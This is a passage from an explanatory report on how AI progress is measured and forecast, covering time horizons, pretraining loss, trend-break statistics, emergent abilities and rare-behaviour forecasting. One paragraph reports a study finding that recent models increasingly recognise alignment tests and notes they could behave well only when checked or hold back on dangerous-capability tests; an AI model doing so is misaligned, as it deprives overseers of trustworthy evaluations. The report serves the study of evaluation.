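METR's own research supports part of this criticism. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check AI agents' fixes for faults in real software. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. METR warned that benchmark scores can overstate how useful agents are when nobody gives them feedback or works to get better results from them.

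In January, METR published a reply to misreadings of the graph and set out the graph's limitations. For the November update, METR tested models' judgement directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. According to Newsroom America, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by these results and welcomed the more creative tests, but said that much more work was needed.

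Unrealistic test tasks make it harder to detect a change in the pace of AI progress mainly if the gap between tests and real work changes over time. If half of the work that passed the tests were unusable every year, METR's time horizons would be too long, but their growth rate could still be correct. If developers increasingly trained models on problems that a computer can check, the horizons could start growing faster while the pace of progress on other work stayed the same.

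### Pretraining loss

Developers can measure a model before it attempts any task. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where *N* is the number of tokens in a test text that the model did not see in training, and *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three logarithms add up to −2.30, so the loss is 0.77. A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0.

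Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as loss. In this example perplexity is 2.15, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

#### OpenAI's case for a shared measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss to compare their models and set common safety standards. He argued that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. He considers progress in this process the key to understanding progress in AI. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a system that can predict a text needs less information to store it.

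*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes results published by OpenAI that companies usually keep secret. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has fallen much faster since early 2026. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

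Unlike training compute, loss reflects how efficiently a developer uses compute, as a METR employee pointed out in a comment collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). This is an advantage because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

But the same blog quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched abilities to loss values after seeing both, so it is extrapolating from a few past cases when it says what it expects at 0.68 to 0.70.

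#### Anthropic's reply and the weaknesses of loss

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

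Kaplan stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. An analyst who followed only the loss of OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 would have missed most of their progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and had nearly the same loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, but they score 126 and 153 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar loss, but they score 138 and 159.

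Companies can also manipulate loss. To look more advanced, a developer could train on text that closely resembles the test text, which would lower the loss without making the model much more useful. If governments or companies limited how low loss could go, developers would instead have an incentive to keep it above the limit. They could stop pretraining early and make up the lost ability with reinforcement learning.

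Comparing the losses of different companies' models is difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 1,000 for both. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 1.0. If the other divides it into 800 longer tokens, its average loss is 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had used for training.

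The blog Don't Worry About the Vase replies that comparisons between companies can wait, because the direction of one company's own models matters most at first. Even those models may be hard to compare. OpenAI's GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tests on a small body of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, although the blog doubts this.

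OpenAI's loss has a break in 2026 that does not currently appear in the ECI or METR's own capability index. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens when working on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Benchmarks include that benefit and loss does not, so both could be accurate. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its main reports.

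### An audit of the public record

Forecasters want to connect these measures with compute to find out how much progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Costa tried to build such a forecast and concluded that the public data were insufficient. He then audited the data for 62 AI systems, up to 12 August 2026. Of these systems, 27 were closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private, and 35 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters.

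Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All the open-weight systems had compute figures, but none had a METR horizon. The missing values result from company policy, so an analyst cannot treat them as random and estimate them from the other systems.

METR supplied 52 (73%) of the 71 quantitative results that Costa examined, and only six results came from peer-reviewed publications. He calculated that the results were less diverse than if two sources had each supplied half. The 52 METR results share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them.

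Costa selected the 62 systems partly because they had the records he needed, so his percentages do not describe AI research as a whole. The missing compute figures are a more serious limitation, because they are for recent closed models, which governments most want to understand.

Costa recommends that anyone replacing a benchmark run a planned group of models on both the old and new versions. He estimates that detecting a 10% distortion in the scale would require roughly 23 to 31 models. His own comparison of METR's two versions used seven. He also reviewed 16 other kinds of measurement, from energy use to field experiments, and found none that could replace the rest as a single number.

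### Scores that understate ability

All these measures except loss depend on elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers choose the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it within ten attempts, provided there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Costa cites research in which fixed budgets understated some models' capabilities and changed how the models ranked.

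Consistently weak elicitation lowers every score but may leave the trend intact. A sudden improvement in elicitation can look like a jump in the models' capability. For example, if a laboratory gives its agents better software, scores may rise without any new model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, has tried to avoid this by giving all models in an evaluation comparable software and token budgets and by reporting cost along with the score.

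Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In a study included in METR's notes for November 2026, researchers used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could behave well only when someone is checking, or hold back on a test of dangerous abilities. The study measured whether models could recognise tests, not whether they lowered their scores on purpose.

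Rerunning older models with the new methods can help show whether higher scores come from better elicitation or better models. If the old models' scores rise as much as the new ones', the pace of model improvement has probably not changed. This works only while the old models are available, and METR had to leave some out of its January 2026 revision because they were no longer publicly available.

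## Testing whether progress has sped up

Once analysts have measured models from several years on one scale, they can test whether the pace of progress has changed. Scores never lie exactly on a line, so progress looks faster in some periods than in others by chance. Change-point detection is a group of statistical methods for judging whether such a difference is a real change in the trend and estimating when it happened.

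### Fitting one line or two

The simplest method starts with a single straight line through the scores of the best models. The analyst then tries two lines that meet at a break date:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

- *t* is time in years, and *τ* is the break date.
- *a* is the score at time 0.
- *b* is the slope before the break.
- *c* is the change in slope, so the slope after the break is b + c. The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until the break and then counts the years since it.

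For each possible break date, a computer finds the values of a, b and c that give the smallest sum of squared errors, where an error is the gap between a score and the line. The analyst keeps the date with the smallest sum and compares the slopes before and after it.

In the invented examples given earlier, the one-time jump and the acceleration had the same scores through year 4: 10, 20, 30 and 55. Two lines that meet in year 3, with slopes of 10 and 25, fit these scores perfectly, so an analyst would find a 2.5-fold acceleration in both cases. The perfect fit means little, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and there are only four scores. By year 6, two lines still fit the acceleration perfectly, but for the one-time jump they reduce the sum of squared errors by only an eighth compared with one line.

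Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because c can be zero. Analysts therefore add a penalty for each adjustable number to a measure of how badly the lines fit, and prefer the lower total. Two common versions are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds 2 per adjustable number, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds ln n per adjustable number, where n is the number of scores.

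Epoch AI applied this method to its capability index, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. The best of 5,000 candidate break dates was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose 1.85-fold, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Fitting two lines instead of one reduced the measure of misfit by 9.2. The penalty for the two extra parameters was 4 under AIC and 5.7 under BIC, so two lines scored better on both, though by a smaller margin on BIC.

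To see how much this result depended on particular models, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the data, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all. Two lines scored better than one on AIC in 90% of the resamples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the range for the break date was March 2023 to August 2024. This is fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but its size and date are much less certain.

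The date is also puzzling because the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, just after that range ends. The formula may have caused this by forcing the two lines to meet. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points higher, and it rose 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out. If scores both jumped and began rising faster that September, a method that does not allow for the jump would date the break too early.

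### How often the test is wrong

AI has had too few trend breaks to measure how often this kind of test is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore tests the method on simulated AI progress, where the date of the acceleration is known. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, and each model took a quarter of the benchmarks. Capability rose linearly until a break date and faster afterward, with random noise added. The researchers estimated capability from the scores alone, using the index formula, and fitted two joined lines to the estimates for the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line's slope exceeded the first's by a set factor.

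With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if it affected all models. Raising the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and they detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

The researchers also simulated progress that never accelerated. The false positive rate averaged 38%, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. They called their method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommended using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study. The real error rate could be higher, because the researchers used the same formula to generate the simulated scores and to analyse them. The simulations also assumed that the noise had a bell-shaped distribution, but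 three of four statistical tests on the real data rejected that assumption.

On the real data, the method put a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. That 1.95-fold increase was just under the twofold threshold for an alarm. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 reduced the increase to about 1.7-fold. An agency that relied on this alarm would therefore have received no warning of the clearest acceleration in the record. A lower threshold would have caught it but also produced more false positives.

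Even when the alarm goes off, it is weak evidence that the pace has doubled. Suppose the chance of a doubling is 10%, and assume the test detects 90% of real doublings, a figure the simulations do not give. In 1,000 such cases, the pace has doubled in 100, and the test raises an alarm in 90 of those. If the false positive rate is 38%, it also raises an alarm in 342 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 432 alarms are real, so an alarm should raise the analyst's belief in a doubling from 10% to about 21%.

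An alarm would raise a 10% belief that progress has sped up to 42% at the lowest false positive rate in the simulations (14%), and to 16% at the highest (54%). For an alarm to be right half the time, the false positive rate would have to be 10%. The absence of an alarm is more informative. At a false positive rate of 38%, it lowers the belief from 10% to about 2%, if enough time has passed for the test to detect a change.

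An agency that ran the test every month would risk a false alarm each time, so its chance of at least one false alarm over a year would be higher than for a single check. Sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checks, limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The researchers suggested them as a likely improvement on their own method.

### Predicting results the curves have not seen

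Analysts can also judge a curve by how well it predicts later results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this for four measures: the capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs. The table lists the eight curves it compared, from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

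| Curve | How the measure grows |
|---|---|
| One line | At a constant rate |
| Two separate lines | At one rate for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| One line with at most one break | At a constant rate, or at two rates if BIC favours a break |
| Line with a logarithmic term | At a rate that rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | At a rate that rises by the same amount each year |
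| Power law | At a rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | At a rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | At a rate that becomes infinite on a particular date |

For the capability index, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions for later models were from their actual scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process. Its main criterion, which it chose in advance, was the average prediction error over the next six months. This method needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that fits noise will usually predict new results badly.

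The capability index, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the change in 2024 was probably both a jump and an acceleration.

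WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggested that this might be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

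On each of the three measures that accelerated, several curves performed about as well as the best one. Epoch AI checked this by removing one result at a time, or a tenth of the days for the daily data, and seeing whether a different curve then performed best. It concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

This uncertainty hardly affects short forecasts but greatly affects long ones. Suppose one curve rises by a constant 14 points a year, while another starts at the same pace but speeds up by 3 points a year every year. After six months, the first has gained 7.0 points and the second 7.4. Nobody could detect that difference, because the 90% interval for a leading model's score is about 6 points wide. After three years, the gains are 42 and 55.5 points, a gap of almost a year's progress at the original pace.

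#### Checking new models against a forecast

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a forecast that makes the next check easier. Epoch fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records on the index and calculated a 90% range for the next record-setting model's score, depending on its release date. The range accounts for uncertainty about the line and for how far individual models fall from it. For a model released on 3 December 2026, the line gives a score of 168.8, and the range is 165.2 to 175.0.

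A score of 178 would be a reason to suspect another acceleration, but a score of 170 would not. Because Epoch AI set the range beforehand, nobody could adjust it to suit the result. One score above the range would not be enough to show that progress had sped up, since about one record in twenty should exceed it even if the trend has not changed. Two or three in a row would be much stronger evidence.

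Epoch AI later moved the index to a Bayesian model, on 4 November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Before comparing new scores with the forecast, analysts should therefore recalculate it with the new method.

### Looking for a break in discoveries

Benchmark scores can rise without much effect outside the test, so METR looked for trend breaks in discoveries, which it defined as any advance in public knowledge, including more efficient algorithms. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), it tested every series for a break in January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in optimisation. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained despite its checks.

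The clearest change was in reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could use to break into software.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

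The increase goes beyond trivial flaws. In cURL, the number rated above low severity rose from 2 to 14. Most of the additional reports for cURL and OpenSSL credited AI or a company that uses it to find flaws, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's did. Much of the rise at Microsoft could therefore come from unrecorded AI use or from people searching harder. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attackers can start using a vulnerability months or years after it is published, so the gap may not last.

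Activity in mathematics increased, but METR found its value hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked five lists of well-known open problems. On one of them, mathematician Ben Green's list of 100, just under two problems a year were solved from 2019 to 2025. Across the five lists, AI had helped solve three problems in 2026 by the time of the study, including half of a two-part problem. METR considered this weak evidence of acceleration.

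A longer list, the problems posed by Paul Erdős, seems to show a clear acceleration. However, METR had to infer when each problem was solved from the years of the cited papers. The reconstructed series also rises in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven optimisation series. Two of them are public contests to train a small AI model as fast as possible, so they are the closest to AI research. In one, AI set the latest recognised record and cut the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a speed-up. Some series would be slow to show a change. For example, Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, has only one major release a year, and METR's data for it end in 2025.

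METR was puzzled by this result, because researchers had reported AI advances on individual optimisation problems. It suggested that the fields may differ because people have spent much more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, because some fields suit current models better, or because some have better records. AI companies may also keep improvements to their own algorithms secret, in which case the public series would omit the discoveries most relevant to future AI progress.

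### Common sources of error

Release timing can make a trend appear to break when it hasn't. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. gw (2026) objected in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the delayed improvements within a few months. Such a delay makes the slope too flat before the break and too steep after it. The improvement in loss would still be real, but it would be a mistake to expect the new slope to continue.

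A change in how often companies release models can have a similar effect, because frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI's April study dealt with this by estimating a score for every day between record-setting models, so that busy periods did not count for more than quiet ones. Its main conclusions stayed the same. A break in the overall record can also come from one company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that this happened with OpenAI in 2024.

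Evidence for recent breaks is especially uncertain because it comes from very few models. In spring 2026, many people thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview marked a new acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compared two estimates of its capability. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. A conversion to Epoch AI's scale put it on the existing trend. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance, catching up with competitors or an unusually large training run, and proposed waiting for the next one or two major models.

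The next two models to set records in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, both scored within two points of the line for reasoning models. Epoch AI used both models to fit the line, so their closeness to it is weaker confirmation than it seems.

With so few points, the choice of models can determine the result. METR also plotted Anthropic's version of the index and drew a faster trend through the recent models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the plot with only public models, only the largest models or only Anthropic's Opus series. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. A reader who saw only one version of the plot could easily be too confident about the size of the acceleration.

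Analysts can also mislead themselves by choosing the break after they have seen the data. By searching through 5,000 dates, Epoch AI was bound to find the one that made the break look most convincing. Counting the date as a single adjustable number probably does not fully correct for that. Trying many measures has the same effect. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated series, each with a false positive rate of 5%, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. METR reduced this problem by using one date for all its series, and Epoch AI did so by testing its curves on later results.

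Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have tried to improve their models. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The three measures that showed acceleration in its study also overlap in what they test, so they are not independent evidence. Epoch AI would like to add other subjects, but few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models.

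## Detecting abilities that appear abruptly

Trend tests use overall scores, which can rise smoothly even when a particular ability appears very quickly. A government could therefore measure general capability accurately and still miss when one dangerous ability emerges, such as planning a cyberattack.

### How a smooth average can hide sudden changes

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them. If usefulness declines from one quantum to the next according to a power law, then approximately

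L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^(−α)

- *n* is the number of quanta the model has learned.
- *L(n)* is its average loss at that point, and *L(∞)* is the loss that would remain if it had learned them all.
- *α* describes how quickly usefulness declines. The quantum in place *k* helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

If α is 0.4, doubling the number of quanta removes 24% of the loss that the model could still avoid. The model gains each quantum in a single step, but the later ones help so rarely that each barely lowers the average loss.

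Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The network learned each subtask abruptly, at different times, while its average loss fell smoothly.

Results for real language models were more mixed. In Pythia, a family of public models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The theory predicts this pattern if most tokens depend on many quanta. Gradual improvement could also have other causes, so the result does not confirm the theory.

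### Real jumps and scoring artefacts

Wei, Tay and colleagues began the debate about sudden abilities with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, explains that if a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score can jump while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly.

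Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success is the same on each step and independent of the others.

| Chance of success on each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

An analyst who records only completed tasks sees almost no progress until the chance of success on each step reaches about 0.8. The completion rate then rises from 11% to 60% as that chance increases to 0.95. An analyst who scores individual steps sees steady improvement and can anticipate the rise.

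The jump can matter even though the scoring rule creates it. An attacker who needs all ten steps to work gains little from a model that succeeds on 70% of them and a great deal from one that succeeds on 95%. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure policymakers care about may itself be all-or-nothing.

Later work has settled part of the dispute by showing that the way tests are scored explains some sudden abilities but not all. Snell and colleagues scored two standard tests by the probability of the correct answer and still found sudden improvement. Barez and colleagues cite several other studies that found sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models. It remains unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

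Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times and varied only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters: models that could do it and models that could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

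They found the same pattern in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its final layer in 80 different ways and retrained it on a mixture that included 10% exam questions. Some versions scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because they did not give valid answers, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large reached about that level every time. A forecast based on one model of each size can therefore mislead, and a better one would include the probability that the next model learns the ability at all. Nobody has repeated this experiment with a frontier model, where even a second training run would be very expensive.

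Forecasts can also fail for reasons other than jumps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As pretraining loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, were very noisy, showed no trend or got worse over some range. The results also depended on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

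### Finer scores and tests during training

The simplest way to detect an ability early is to use a finer score, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. If that probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and then to 0.1, the model might still choose a wrong answer every time, but the score has improved tenfold twice.

Developers often forecast in two stages, predicting pretraining loss from compute and then test scores from loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), researchers have found that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design, as long as they were pretrained on the same data. A developer that changes its data may have to establish the relationship between loss and test scores again. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a method that works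 only when a model ranks a list of possible answers. It is less clear what to measure when the model has to write a program.

These forecasts can extend to much larger training runs once models have started to do well on a task. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted scores for a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Forecasting is much harder when every existing model still scores no better than chance.

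Developers can also test checkpoints, the copies of a model they save during training. Barez and colleagues describe a test for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict what comes next. The test compares the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In one set of models, this difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

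In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 154 checkpoints from each of 50 Pythia training runs, with ten runs at each of five model sizes. All 20 runs at the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, one of the tasks tested, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs of the same size. Other research that Barez and colleagues cite found that abilities usually appear at similar stages in different runs, with a few large exceptions. These findings may differ only in degree, since Baherwani and colleagues looked at single examples, whose timing could vary more than that of a broad ability.

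Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens a model uses for each prediction. The researchers copied these patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier checkpoint then gained most of the ability, so learning the right patterns seems to have been the main obstacle.

Checkpoint tests detect an ability only after training has produced it, but they can still give a company weeks or months of warning before release.

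### Signals inside the model

Getting warning of an ability before it appears may require looking inside the model. A progress measure is a number, calculated from a model's internal workings, that changes gradually as the model builds what it needs for an ability. Barez and colleagues describe networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks first memorise their training examples, and their scores on new examples jump only much later. Researchers worked out how a finished network did the calculation, then looked for the same method in versions saved earlier in training. They found that it had been developing throughout the period when the score was flat.

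Those researchers already knew what to look for. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all evidence for early warning from inside models is retrospective in this way. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is an exception. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed and tried to predict when each would learn to copy repeated sequences. Before models can do this, they need a component that looks back at the previous token, so his rule raised an alarm when a score for that component reached a set level.

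The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training time. A rule that used overall loss was equally good at ranking the models from earliest to latest to gain the ability, but it gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed his forecast as a 300-step range and tested it on two new set-ups. The ability appeared within that range in 10 of 10 runs on one and 9 of 10 on the other.

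To measure false alarms, he also trained models that could not learn to copy. The rule raised none in the original setup. He then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for something other than copying, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was impossible. All ten false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying.

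The length of the warning also depended on how Howe trained the models. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. But the alarm still came after about 84% of the steps needed for the ability to appear. By this rule, if the alarm comes at step 10,000, the ability should appear near step 11,900.

Howe's study is good evidence that such forecasts are possible, but its models had only two layers and the ability was simple and well understood. For an ability such as planning a cyberattack, nobody knows which component to watch. The false alarms also show that a signal can work in one setting and fail completely in another.

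### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Another approach makes the ability appear early. Fine-tuning is extra training on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it allows weaker models to rise above the level of guessing, and that more examples allow still weaker models to do so. They describe a model's score as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

- *L* is the model's pretraining loss.
- *E* is the loss at which the ability appears.
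- *B* is the score from guessing, and *A* is how quickly scores rise once the loss falls below E.

Researchers fine-tuned many checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples and fitted a curve relating the number of examples to the loss at which the ability appeared. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model would show the ability without fine-tuning. They checked this forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

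The forecasts were within 0.1 loss units of the correct value on all four benchmarks. The researchers then removed the most advanced checkpoints and repeated the forecasts to see how far ahead the method worked.

| Benchmark | Increase in training compute across which the forecast succeeded |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3-fold |
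| CommonsenseQA | 1.9-fold |

The training compute of frontier models has more than quadrupled each year, so the best of these results gives about a year of warning and the worst gives less than six months. The researchers also knew in advance that larger models had the abilities. They made only one forecast beyond existing models, that Meta's LLaMA 2 series would start to succeed on a hard programming benchmark at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check it because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

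Fine-tuning might work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. It also requires examples of the task, which may be scarce or unsafe to collect for a dangerous ability.

### Predicting from other models' scores

Analysts can also forecast abilities without training new models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using benchmark scores from about 100 public models. They summarised each model's scores as a few underlying abilities and assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that the researchers could predict from smaller models' results. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from results on simpler benchmarks.

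This evidence seems to conflict with Lourie and colleagues' finding that most tasks scale irregularly. But the two studies predict scores from different measurements, and a set of benchmark results may contain information that pretraining loss lacks.

Public scores can mislead because developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that this can make scores look more predictable. Because the practice has changed over time, it can also distort comparisons between older and newer models. Forecasts based on existing models may also fail when a developer introduces a new training method, which is when a government would most want a warning.

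### Forecasting rare behaviours

Some dangerous behaviours are too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, and each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer that day is 63%. A test of 2,000 requests would almost certainly find none, and that result would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.15%.

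*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from small tests. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. Testers can estimate this by repeating the query many times, or they can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model gives to each token. Both approaches can provide information even from queries on which the model seems safe.

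Much of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such maximums. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern for a transformed version of the probabilities, which leads to

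−log₁₀ Q(n) = c·n^(−k)

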